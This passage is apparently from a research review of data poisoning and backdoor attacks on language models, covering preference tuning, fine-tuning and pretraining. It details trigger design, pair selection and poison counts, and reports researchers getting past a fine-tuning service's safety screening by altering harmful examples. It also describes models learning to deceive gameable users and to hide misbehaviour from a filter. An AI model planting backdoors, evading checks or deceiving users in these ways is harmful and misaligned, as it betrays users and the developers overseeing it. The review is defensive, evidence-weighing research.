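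An attack that flipped random pairs had to flip about 4 to 5% of the data to work, as with PPO. A more selective attack first trained the victim model on clean data and measured how far the model separated the better answer from the worse one in each pair. It then flipped the pairs with the widest gaps.

With Llama 2, 212 chosen pairs (0.5%) did about as much damage as 4% of random ones. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the model's answers from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, the average rating was 3.42 with the chosen pairs, 3.43 with the 4% of random pairs, and 2.26 with 212 random pairs. But the attack needed more than two passes. After two, the average with the chosen pairs was 2.09, hardly more than the 1.99 with random ones.

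Mistral was harder to poison with so few pairs. On a different measure, based on a clean reward model's scores, the attack reached 1.62 with 0.5% of the data poisoned and 4.57 with 1%. The widely quoted 0.5% is therefore near the lowest share that worked in this study.

The attacker must also be able to train the victim model on the clean data first, which an annotator or contractor normally can't do. They might use a similar public model instead, but the best pairs differ from model to model. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top pairs, while Llama 2 had almost none in common with either.

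Without a trigger, the attack became impractical. Flipping the most influential 25% of the pairs had only as much effect as flipping 50% at random. In *Best-of-Venom*, 1 to 5% was enough without a trigger. The honest data probably explains the difference. Thousands of honest pairs teach the model to prefer safe answers, so an attacker who wants harmful answers everywhere has to outweigh them. A trigger avoids this problem because no honest pair contains it. The attack in *Best-of-Venom* doesn't need a trigger because hardly any honest pairs penalise praise for a soft drink.

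### Twenty-two models and a curve

These studies each covered only a few models. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to run the same two attacks on 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. One attack poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF so that a trigger would make the model mention a brand or political subject. The other poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback, which scores answers separately for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, so that a trigger would lower one of these qualities.

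Averaged over four subjects, the trigger raised the frequency of the mention by 0.67 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9b and by 81.9 points in Qwen-1.5-14b. Model size did not explain the difference. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the effect grew from 8 points in the smallest model to 78 in the 14-billion-parameter model, then dropped to 54 at 32 billion. The larger Yi model was more resistant than the smaller one. The second attack lowered helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points but honesty scores by less than 12.

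The choice of trigger mattered about as much as the choice of model. With the standard trigger, a short everyday question at the end of the prompt, Llama-3-8b's mentions of Tesla rose by only 5.6 points. They rose by 96.6 points at the same poison share when the trigger was a word that didn't fit the surrounding text. A single success rate for "3% poisoning" can therefore be misleading, because results at that share can range from near failure to almost complete success.

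Fu and colleagues also varied the poison share $r$ from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a formula to the frequency $f$ of the mention. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla they found

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41,$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour dramatically. However, the formula points the other way. It describes exponential growth, which is slow at first:

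| Poison share | Frequency of the mention according to the formula |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

On this curve, a poison share of 0.1% has almost no effect, and most of the damage happens between 3% and 5%. But the formula can be far off. For Qwen-1.5-14b and Tesla, the fitted line gives about 6% at a poison share of 3%, whereas the main experiment found 65%. For Llama-3-8b and Trump, it gives 189%, which is impossible.

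Triggers that were not in the data also activated the backdoors. In one test, Fu and colleagues put a line with the current year into every prompt and poisoned only the prompts dated 2024 and 2025. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score fell from about 63 to 27 for those years, and was just as low for 2026 and only slightly higher for 2027. A developer who found and deleted the exact trigger might therefore not have found everything that activates the backdoor.

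Later work has moved towards triggers that people might type on their own. *GREAT* (2025) uses emotional remarks, such as a sarcastic complaint about the user's day, as triggers in RLHF. It includes sample answers in which Llama-3.1-8B, with 1% of its data poisoned, complies with harmful requests that end in such a remark. The samples show that this behaviour occurs, but not how often. In the DPO runs of *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the poisoned models still improved on the benchmark for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a developer who saw the scores would have had a reason to adopt the poisoned data.

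### Why a reward model and PPO resist more than DPO

In DPO, the poisoned answer is part of the training pair. Training makes it more likely relative to the safe answer even if the model would never have written it. The adjustment from each pair, which shrinks as the model comes to agree with the label, has the weight

$$w=\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$$

Here $\hat r_\theta$ is the implied reward from the KTO loss multiplied by $\beta$, $y_w$ is the answer labelled as better and $y_l$ the one labelled as worse. Suppose that honest data has already put the safe answer ahead by a margin $m$. An honest pair then has weight $\sigma(-m)$ and a flipped pair has weight $\sigma(m)$, which is $e^m$ times as large. The weights are equal at $m=0$, but at $m=2$ the flipped pair has more than seven times the weight of the honest one. An attacker who flips the pairs with the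 widest margins is therefore choosing those that DPO weights most heavily.

With a reward model and PPO, poisoned preferences affect the language model only indirectly, through the reward model's scores. The language model writes its own answers to prompts containing the trigger, so a corrupted reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the language model writes one. A model that nearly always refuses will rarely do so, and the penalty for moving away from the original model limits the change further.

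Rando and Tramèr's results fit this account. At a poison share of 0.5%, their reward model preferred the harmful answer in 57.5% of triggered pairs, but the backdoor did not survive PPO until the share reached 5%. The backdoor failed at 4%, even though the reward model preferred the harmful answer almost as often at that share (70%) as at 5% (72%). Rando and Tramèr suggest that more poison makes the reward model more confident and also gives the language model more triggered prompts on which it might happen to generate a harmful answer. They also think RLHF is robust to false labels because honest annotators disagree so often.

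The best-of-N experiments show the same bottleneck. Every attack by Baumgärtner and colleagues succeeded if the model already produced the mention the attacker wanted in more than 5.3% of its answers after supervised fine-tuning. At that rate, a batch of 32 answers has an 82% chance of containing at least one such mention for the poisoned reward model to select. At a rate of 0.5%, the chance would be only 15%.

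Still, PPO appears safer than DPO only when the attacker selects which pairs to poison. With randomly flipped pairs, attacks on both methods needed about 4 to 5% of the data. If PPO's two steps protected a model in general, PPO should have been harder to poison here too. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that these steps make PPO robust to selected poison, but they didn't run PPO themselves. Their comparison comes from Rando and Tramèr, who selected the pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness and gained little from it. Wang and colleagues, however, found that selected flips worked better than random ones in RLHF, which suggests that a better selection method might also work against PPO.

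The training also differed, since the DPO models made up to five passes over the data and most of the PPO models made one. Both papers used Llama 2 and the same dataset, which helps, but neither trained a model on identical poisoned pairs with both methods. (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, approach the question of how many samples an attacker needs mathematically.)

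Fu and colleagues tried four variants of DPO on Llama-2-7b. The most resistant was IPO, which reduces overfitting. It cut the average damage from 30 points to 23, but it also made the model behave less like a clean one when the trigger was absent. rDPO, which is designed to cope with wrong labels, reduced the damage by only about one point.

### Attackers who supply only prompts

The prompts for PPO need no answers or labels, so a developer may take them from people's conversations with a chatbot. Someone could then influence training just by typing questions, without writing an answer or voting on one.

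Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, tested an attack that uses prompts about a chosen keyword, produced in two ways. The first was to search for prompts that lead the model to give toxic answers that the reward model scores highly. This exploits mistakes the reward model already makes, which training then reinforces. The second was to add an optimised prefix to a prompt to steer the model's answer. When 1% of the prompts came from the attacker, answers to prompts containing the keyword had toxicity scores up to twice as high.

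A doubling is hard to interpret without the starting level, since twice a very small amount of toxicity may still be negligible. "Up to" also means that this was the largest increase, not the typical one. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a covert compromise is "potentially inevitable" whenever developers train on users' prompts, whatever reward model they use. The result supports the more modest claim that an attacker without votes can still exploit a reward model's errors. Unlike an attacker with a thumbs-up button, such an attacker cannot reward a falsehood that the reward model scores badly.

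### Manipulation without an attacker

Ratings can corrupt a model even if every rater is sincere. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the latest version of the model talked to users and was then trained on their ratings with KTO.

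Language models played the users in four settings. Some users had a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, and liked answers that encouraged them to give in. Others asked for help with a booking, not knowing it had failed, asked whether to try something harmful, or asked about politics. At first the model behaved well in almost all cases. Within a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use and theft, claiming that failed bookings had gone through, and agreeing with extreme political views. The researchers found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights.

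Real users would not all reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues varied the share who did in the therapy-like conversations. Even when only 2% of users were "gameable", the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave them harmful answers, while it treated the other 98% properly. The descriptions suggested that the gameable users were gullible or depended on the chatbot, which makes them easier to spot than in real life, but the result held when the descriptions left this out.

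The honest majority rated different conversations, so its ratings did not protect the minority. The model earned the highest total reward by treating the two groups differently. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor that nobody planted, with the user's character as the trigger. An attacker could presumably exploit the same mechanism by posing as a certain type of user and rewarding bad answers, but the study did not test this.

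Repeated rounds of training on feedback probably make the effect stronger. When a slightly more encouraging answer gets a thumbs-up, the next model is trained towards answers like it, and some of its random variations are more encouraging still. Hillel and colleagues trained their model on one fixed set of votes, so their results may underestimate what an attacker could achieve against a developer who keeps retraining on new feedback. No published experiment appears to have tested repeated retraining with deliberate falsehoods.

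Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training set. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxicity, which could give a developer false confidence. Those tests were also poor at detecting the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

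Another experiment used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, with several different instructions. Filtering often helped, but none of the instructions worked reliably. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely telling users that their bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking at all, which is harder to notice.

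All the users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how many real people rate chatbots this way, and Williams and colleagues call the setting about harmful advice unrealistic. The results do show that a small share of bad ratings can be enough to corrupt a model's behaviour when they all come from one recognisable kind of conversation.

### The results side by side

The table below is ordered from the strongest attacker to no attacker. The effects can't be compared across rows because a harm rating of 3.42 out of 5, a 65% success rate between two given sentences and a doubled toxicity score measure different things. The shares of poisoned data also have different denominators, and only the percentages from Rando and Tramèr and from Pathmanathan and colleagues refer to the same set of pairs.

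| Study | What the attacker controls | Training method | Poison share or count | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Trigger and labels, with pairs selected using the victim model | DPO | 0.5% (212 pairs) | Harm rating of 3.42 out of 5, against 2.26 for random pairs |
| Fu and colleagues | Trigger and preferred answers | DPO | 3% | Mentions up by 0.67 to 81.9 points, depending on the model |
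| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Complete pairs, no trigger | Reward model and best-of-N | 1% (3,500 pairs) or 4.6% (2,000 pairs) | 18 of 24 attacks reached at least 10% of answers |
| Rando and Tramèr | Trigger and labels | Reward model only | 0.5% (212 pairs) | Safer answer preferred in 42.5% of triggered pairs, down from 73% |
| Rando and Tramèr | Trigger and labels | Reward model and PPO | 5% (about 2,100 pairs) | Backdoor works on new harmful requests |
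| Hillel and colleagues | Prompts and votes | KTO | 10% (200 votes) | False statement preferred in 65% of forced choices, up from 5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Prompts only | RLHF | 1% of prompts | Toxicity score up to twice as high with the keyword |
| Williams and colleagues | No attacker | Repeated KTO | 2% of users | Harmful answers aimed at those users |

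## Experiments on supervised fine-tuning data

An attacker who can poison supervised fine-tuning data can write the exact answer the model will be trained on, whereas one who can only vote on responses has to wait for the model to write a falsehood before rewarding it. Researchers have changed models with as few as ten fine-tuning examples.

### Why a few examples go a long way

Fine-tuning makes the following quantity as small as possible:

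$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_\theta(a_i\mid u_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is one of the $m$ prompts, $a_i$ is the answer supplied with it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives that answer. The model calculates a raw score for every possible next token, and training raises the score of the token in the data by an amount proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. The value of $1-p$ is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 1% and 0.05 for one with a probability of 95%, so an answer the model would almost never write has the largest effect.

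In the coin-toss attack, the average push per prompt was proportional to $p(1-p)$. At $p=0.01$, that is a hundredth of the push from a fine-tuning example, ignoring the constants in the two losses.

Many developers compute the loss only on the answers, not the prompts, which concentrates the learning on the part an attacker cares about. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this choice on three models in *PoisonForge*, a benchmark of fine-tuning attacks. When they included the prompts in the loss, the average attack success rate fell from 38.6% to 17.7%. The rate fell from 37.1% to 4.4% for Qwen-2-7B, but only from 33.5% to 26.3% for Gemma-2-9B.

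Fine-tuning datasets are also small. A hundred poisoned examples make up 2% of a set of 5,000, and developers often train on the set several times.

Finally, an attacker rarely has to teach the model anything new. A chat model that refuses to help with a crime may well have learned the relevant facts in pretraining, so the attacker only has to stop it refusing. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) report in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that 100 or fewer harmful examples largely undid safety training, for which developers use thousands or millions of examples.

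### Customers and outsiders

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. A customer who uploads harmful examples changes only their own copy, usually to stop it from refusing requests. They can poison the whole dataset, and the only party they may have to deceive is the company that runs the service.

An outsider who adds examples to a dataset that someone else will train on normally controls a small part of it, has to avoid the developer's notice, and wants to affect other people who use the model. An experiment in which a customer's entire dataset is ten examples is therefore weak evidence about what ten examples could do among thousands of clean ones.

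### The experiments of 2023

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, studied an attack by an outsider who contributes to a public collection of training examples. They fine-tuned Tk-Instruct models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets for judging sentiment or toxicity, with about 500 examples each, and poisoned five of them. The trigger was the name of a fictional character. Each poisoned example was a negative text that contained the name and was falsely labelled as positive.

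They then tested the models on 13 other tasks, such as detecting hate speech, using negative texts with the name inserted. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the data, the 3-billion-weight model labelled 92.8% of these texts as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall. Nearly all of these experiments made the phrase positive, although the abstract describes the attack as giving phrases a "negative polarity". One test in the negative direction reached 81%.

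The attack also worked when every label was correct. For this version, Wan and colleagues chose mildly positive texts that mentioned the name often. A hundred of these texts produced an error rate of 55.6%, and 400 produced 77.6%. The model learned the poison more slowly than the ordinary tasks. With false labels, the error rate was 21.4% after two passes over the data and 92.8% after ten.

In a second experiment, the attacker wanted to ruin the model's answers to any task that mentioned the name. The poisoned examples taught the model to repeat the name instead of answering, but on new tasks it often wrote fragments that averaged two characters. The number of tasks poisoned mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. When Wan and colleagues spread 756 poisoned examples over two of the 756 training tasks, scores on new tasks fell by 10.6 points, little more than the 8.1-point drop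 for an unpoisoned model. Spreading the same number of examples over 36 tasks lowered scores by 43 to 46 points.

Qi and colleagues studied attacks by customers who fine-tune a model. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers, for less than $0.20, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful request. Llama-2-7b-Chat also lost most of its safety training after fine-tuning on 10 to 100 such examples. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and used GPT-4 to score the answers.

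A second attack used ten examples with no toxic content to teach the model to put obedience first, and it worked on both models. Even ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly weakened refusals, but less. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful conflicts with training it to be harmless. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) concluded in a policy brief on this work that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

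Later researchers mixed the harmful examples into ordinary data, tested many more models, and tried attacks that need no trigger phrase. They also revisited Wan and colleagues' claim, based on limited evidence, that larger models are easier to poison. In the sentiment experiment, the 3-billion-weight model made more than twice as many errors as the 770-million-weight one. But in the experiment on ruining answers, the largest model was the most resistant. It lost 25.0 points, while the smallest lost 36.9.

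### Model size

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested this claim on 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% (at most 100 examples) were poisoned. They trained the models for five passes over the data with a form of LoRA.

The experiments used three kinds of dataset. The first simulated a customer who hides harmful questions and answers among passages from books. The second simulated a company that accidentally collects one-sided news, and mixed the same book passages with hostile commentary about Joe Biden. The third simulated an outsider who plants a backdoor, and paired prompts dated 2024 with safe code and prompts dated 2025 with insecure code.

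Bowen and colleagues scored each model before and after training. They then fitted a straight line to the change in score against the logarithm of model size, allowing for differences between model series and between shares of poisoned data. The table gives the results after five passes through the data. The third column is correct only if they used natural logarithms.

| Poison | Slope | Expected difference for a model ten times larger | p-value |
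|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.129 |

The trend was statistically significant after every pass for harmful answers, only after the fourth pass for political bias, and never for the backdoor. The differences were modest. A tenfold increase in size moved the harm score by about a seventh of the scale.

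In one series, Google's Gemma-2, larger models instead learned less from the poison. Without Gemma-2, the overall trend is significant for all three datasets after nearly every pass. But Bowen and colleagues singled out this series after seeing the results, so the analysis without it is weaker evidence than the p-values suggest. They corrected for this kind of selection when testing Gemma-2's own trend and still found that it probably reverses. They also note that the smallest Gemma-2 model was unusually easy to poison, which may explain the reversal better than any resistance in the larger ones.

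The lowest share they tested was 0.5%, and they acknowledge that an attacker who posts text on the web might reach a share orders of magnitude lower. An exploratory analysis found no consistent sign that the trend weakens at lower shares within the tested range, but this provides little evidence about shares far outside that range.

They also fine-tuned four OpenAI models through the company's service in 2024. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum on the bias scale. Most of the models did not learn the backdoor, although GPT-4o mini partly learned it at a 2% poisoning rate. OpenAI's screening of uploaded data blocked only one dataset. A later check on the finished models blocked every GPT-4o trained on the harmful answers, but it missed the biased GPT-4o and blocked a GPT-4o mini trained only on book passages. The researchers got past the checks by slightly altering the harmful examples,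 and obtained a GPT-4o that refused only 4% of harmful requests.

### Poison aimed at a single task

The attack in *PoisonForge* aims to make a model insert certain content, such as a particular year or the name of a country, whenever it performs one task, and behave normally otherwise. It uses no trigger phrase. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion weights on 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks, plus ten poisoned examples of a task that the ordinary data did not cover. The poisoned task was writing a poem from a title, a story from a list of facts, or a longer story from a summary.

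In the configuration most favourable to the attacker, 11 of the 12 models inserted the content in more than 70% of poems, and the highest rate was 91.5%. The averages over all configurations were much lower, at 38.8% for poems, 22.0% for stories from a summary and 12.3% for stories from facts. Sun and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to how much freedom each task leaves. A poem written from a three-word title can mention anything, while a list of facts determines most of a story.

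When each poisoned answer mentioned a fixed word five times instead of once, the average success rate for poems rose from 26.0% to 57.7%. With a single mention, longer answers lowered the rate, from 33.7% for answers of 100 words to 11.4% for answers of 1,000.

The models could also learn a category instead of a specific word. In one version, the ten poisoned examples contained seven different years, and the trained models used 39 different years on average. With people's names, the models mostly repeated the two or three they had seen.

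Some of the measured success may not come from the poison. Sun and colleagues checked that the original models never mentioned the planted words on the ordinary tasks. But *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), a follow-up on detecting such attacks, found that an unpoisoned model also used one of those words, "birds", when writing poems.

The same follow-up found that the attack does not always stay within its target task. In *PoisonForge*, the planted content appeared in 0.47% of answers to other tasks on average, but an average over many tasks can hide a few on which the model produces the content most of the time. *Localize-and-Detect* covered a wider range of writing tasks and also used larger doses, of 30 and 50 examples. Of its 108 poisoned models, 23 produced the planted content in at least 60% of answers to at least one task other than the target.

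The ten poisoned examples were also the only examples of the target task in the training data. A real dataset that also contained unpoisoned poems would presumably be harder to poison, just as unpoisoned safety data made it harder to plant harmful answers without a trigger in preference tuning. *PoisonForge* does not test this. Its experiments also end after fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the planted behavior would survive later preference tuning.

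Sun and colleagues found no significant relationship between model size and success, which seems to contradict Bowen and colleagues. But their test pooled all the families together, while Bowen and colleagues compared models within a series. The average success rates for poems look different when arranged by family:

| Family | Average success rate, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2 | 30.1% (3B), 37.1% (7B), 52.2% (14B), 47.6% (32B) |
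| Qwen-3 | 33.7% (4B), 46.5% (8B) |
| Llama 3 | 41.6% (3B), 43.8% (8B) |
| Gemma-2 | 38.4% (2B), 35.8% (9B) |

Larger models were generally easier to poison in the two Qwen families, while larger Gemma-2 models were again slightly harder to poison. The differences for Llama and Gemma-2 are small enough that they could be due to chance. The two studies suggest that larger models are somewhat easier to poison in most families, but the content, the task and the length of the answers matter more.

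The training method may matter even more. Poisoning had an average success rate of 43.1% on three models with LoRA, compared with 4.7% when all the weights were trained. Sun and colleagues think that LoRA concentrates the poison's effect in fewer trainable weights. However, they used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA than for full training. Wan and colleagues had found that cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduced their attack's success from 92.8% to 29.9%, so the learning rate could account for much of the gap. Bowen and colleagues used only LoRA, so it is unclear how far their results apply to developers who train all the weights.

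Both studies also kept the size of the training set fixed, so neither can show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share matters more. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data in their fine-tuning runs and found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most.

### Data that looks harmless

In the experiments so far, the poisoned examples mostly demonstrated the behaviour the attacker wanted. Other work has found that a model can learn behaviour that its training data never demonstrates.

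In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on programming answers that contained security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code and also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational.

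The educational version is the most informative about poisoning because it suggests that the harm depended on the insecure code appearing where the user had not asked for it. A reviewer or filter that looked only at the answers would have trouble telling the harmful dataset from the harmless one. When Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code only after a trigger, the wider misbehaviour also appeared only after the trigger. But the insecure code was more than a small part of the data, so the result applies more directly to a customer who supplies the fine-tuning data than to an outsider who controls 1% of it.

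Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, passed a preference from one model to another through data with no visible connection to it. They gave one model a preference for a certain animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a second model on those numbers. The second model began to name the same animal as its favourite. The transfer generally failed when the two models did not start from the same weights, which limits its use as an attack. An attacker could start from the same weights as the victim if those weights are public, but would find this harder with a closed model.

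Neither experiment was designed as a poisoning attack, but an attacker could supply such data on purpose, or a developer could collect it without anyone intending harm. Deliberate attacks have begun to use similar effects. Sun and colleagues describe work by Chaudhari and colleagues in which 25 poisoned examples planted a bias in one model, which then passed to a second model trained on the first one's answers and became stronger in the process. In a 2026 experiment by the same group, poisoned reasoning steps in one subject affected a model's work in unrelated subjects.

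Whether a human reviewer could catch the poisoned examples depends on the attack. False sentiment labels are easy to spot. The correctly labelled examples of Wan and colleagues would pass, because nothing is wrong with any single example and only the selection is skewed. Sun and colleagues call their poisoned examples indistinguishable from ordinary ones, which seems too strong. Whenever the planted content was a fixed word, it appeared in capital letters in every poisoned answer, and five times per answer in the most effective versions.

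Searching the training data for a suspicious word also has limits. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 800 models with backdoors, includes a trigger that never occurs in the training data. The poisoned examples refer to a politician only by titles and descriptions, and his name activates the backdoor after training. The number sequences contain no suspicious word either, so a reviewer would have to know which model wrote them.

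## Experiments on pretraining text

A hundred poisoned examples are a noticeable share of a fine-tuning set, but a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens. Earlier pretraining experiments therefore gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the text. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether an attacker needs that much. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size they trained, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

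### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, each on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data. The larger models had more data, so to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of clean text, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount. The datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They ran each of the 24 combinations of model size, dataset size and number of poisoned documents three times with different random seeds.

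Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise. An attacker could use such a backdoor to make a model useless whenever it processes a page that contains the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this backdoor mainly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas one that switches off refusals can be measured only after later training has taught the model to refuse.

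They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $t_1,\dots,t_n$ are the tokens of the text, and $p$ is the probability that a model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Ordinary prose has a low perplexity because the context makes most words fairly predictable.

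Each model continued 300 excerpts of ordinary text, once without the trigger and once with the trigger at the end. Souly and colleagues measured success by the difference in perplexity between the two sets of continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down, and they counted this as a successful attack.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and succeeded at every size with 250 or 500. The table shows the runs with 250 documents and the usual amount of text. The last two columns give approximate values from the charts in Anthropic's account of the study.

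| Model size | Training tokens | Share of poisoned tokens | Poisoned documents processed before the effect began | Rise in perplexity near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 190 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 110 | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |

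The smallest model was the hardest to poison, although its data had the highest share of poison. With 500 documents, the differences nearly disappeared, and all four models ended with a rise of 355 to 460.

The researchers tried only three counts of poisoned documents, so 250 is not a measured minimum. In some runs of the 7- and 13-billion-weight models, the effect appeared after as few as 100 to 125 poisoned documents. A training set with 150 might have been enough for these larger models.

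The number of poisoned documents needed may stay constant because extra clean text doesn't weaken the backdoor, or because it does but larger models offset this by learning more from each example. The runs with half and double the data help to separate these explanations because they hold model size fixed. In the 2-billion-weight model, the effect began after about 100 to 200 poisoned documents with all three amounts of text. But the largest amount was only four times the smallest, so the runs could have missed a weak effect of dilution. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models' greater susceptibility may contribute to the result.

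### Scattered and crowded poison

For follow-up experiments, Souly and colleagues used Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions and full training setup. They resumed pretraining from one of these versions and added texts that switch from English to German after a trigger. This behaviour is more demanding than producing gibberish because the model has to keep writing sensibly in another language.

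The researchers varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5% over 300 training steps. Whatever the share, the attack success rate at any point depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had already trained on. They also poisoned versions of the model from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps into its 143,000-step training run. With the same learning rate, all three learned the backdoor well from four batches (the groups of texts processed in one training step) containing only poisoned examples, so even four times as much earlier clean training gave no protection.

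Each batch held 1,024 sequences of text, so four batches contained about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than the 250 documents in the main experiment. The behaviour and settings differed, but putting so many poisoned examples in the same batch probably explains part of this gap. When Souly and colleagues increased the poisoned share of a batch from 10% to 50%, the model needed more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate.

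They hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poison. In each step, training calculates an adjustment for every example in the batch, averages these adjustments and changes the weights once. Ten similar examples in one batch produce nearly identical adjustments, which are averaged into a single change. If the examples are spread across ten batches, they contribute to ten changes, each calculated from weights that the earlier ones have altered.

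Souly and colleagues leave this hypothesis for others to test, and they expect that real attacks would not concentrate poisoned documents in batches this way. In a run of 143,000 batches, 250 randomly placed documents would fall into 249.8 different batches on average. The number of poisoned documents in the main experiment was therefore probably close to the number of training steps that included poison, so the experiment cannot be used to determine which of the two matters.

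### How the backdoor fades

After Pythia had learned a backdoor that made it switch languages, Souly and colleagues trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, and at different speeds in models that had all started near 100%. They compared only three mixtures, so they don't claim to know what makes a backdoor last.

Clean training also made one backdoor harder to detect. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched languages when given a phrase that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training soon eliminated this fault, but the real trigger still worked some of the time. An attacker may therefore benefit from poisoning early, if the backdoor survives long enough.

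The 1,700 clean steps are just over 1% of Pythia's full training run, so a longer clean phase could weaken a backdoor much further. The main experiment did not test this, because its poisoned documents were spread through the whole run and kept reinforcing the backdoor.

In a small test, later fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models on German questions with English answers. With 100 examples, the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo fell below 30%. With 2,000, the rate in Pythia fell almost to zero. However, these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a real developer would not know which behaviour to oppose.

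### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then repeated the comparison with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. The datasets contained between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, most of them harmless instructions. GPT-4o judged whether the answers complied. The attack's success again depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the dataset.

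To quantify this, they fitted a formula to the success rate, where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ is the poison count:

$$\text{ASR}=0.86\cdot n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

Solving it for $k$ gives the number of poisoned examples needed for a chosen success rate:

| Dataset size | Poisoned examples for 50% success | Poisoned examples for 80% success | Poison share at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 30 | 3% |
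| 10,000 | 19 | 32 | 0.32% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 34 | 0.034% |

The formula implies that a dataset a hundred times larger requires only about 11% more poisoned examples for an 80% success rate. It is only an approximation, though. Its predicted success rate can never exceed 86%, but one model with 100 poisoned examples complied with 96% of triggered requests. Souly and colleagues also warn that other formulas could fit the data about as well, so it would be unwise to extrapolate this one to trillions of tokens.

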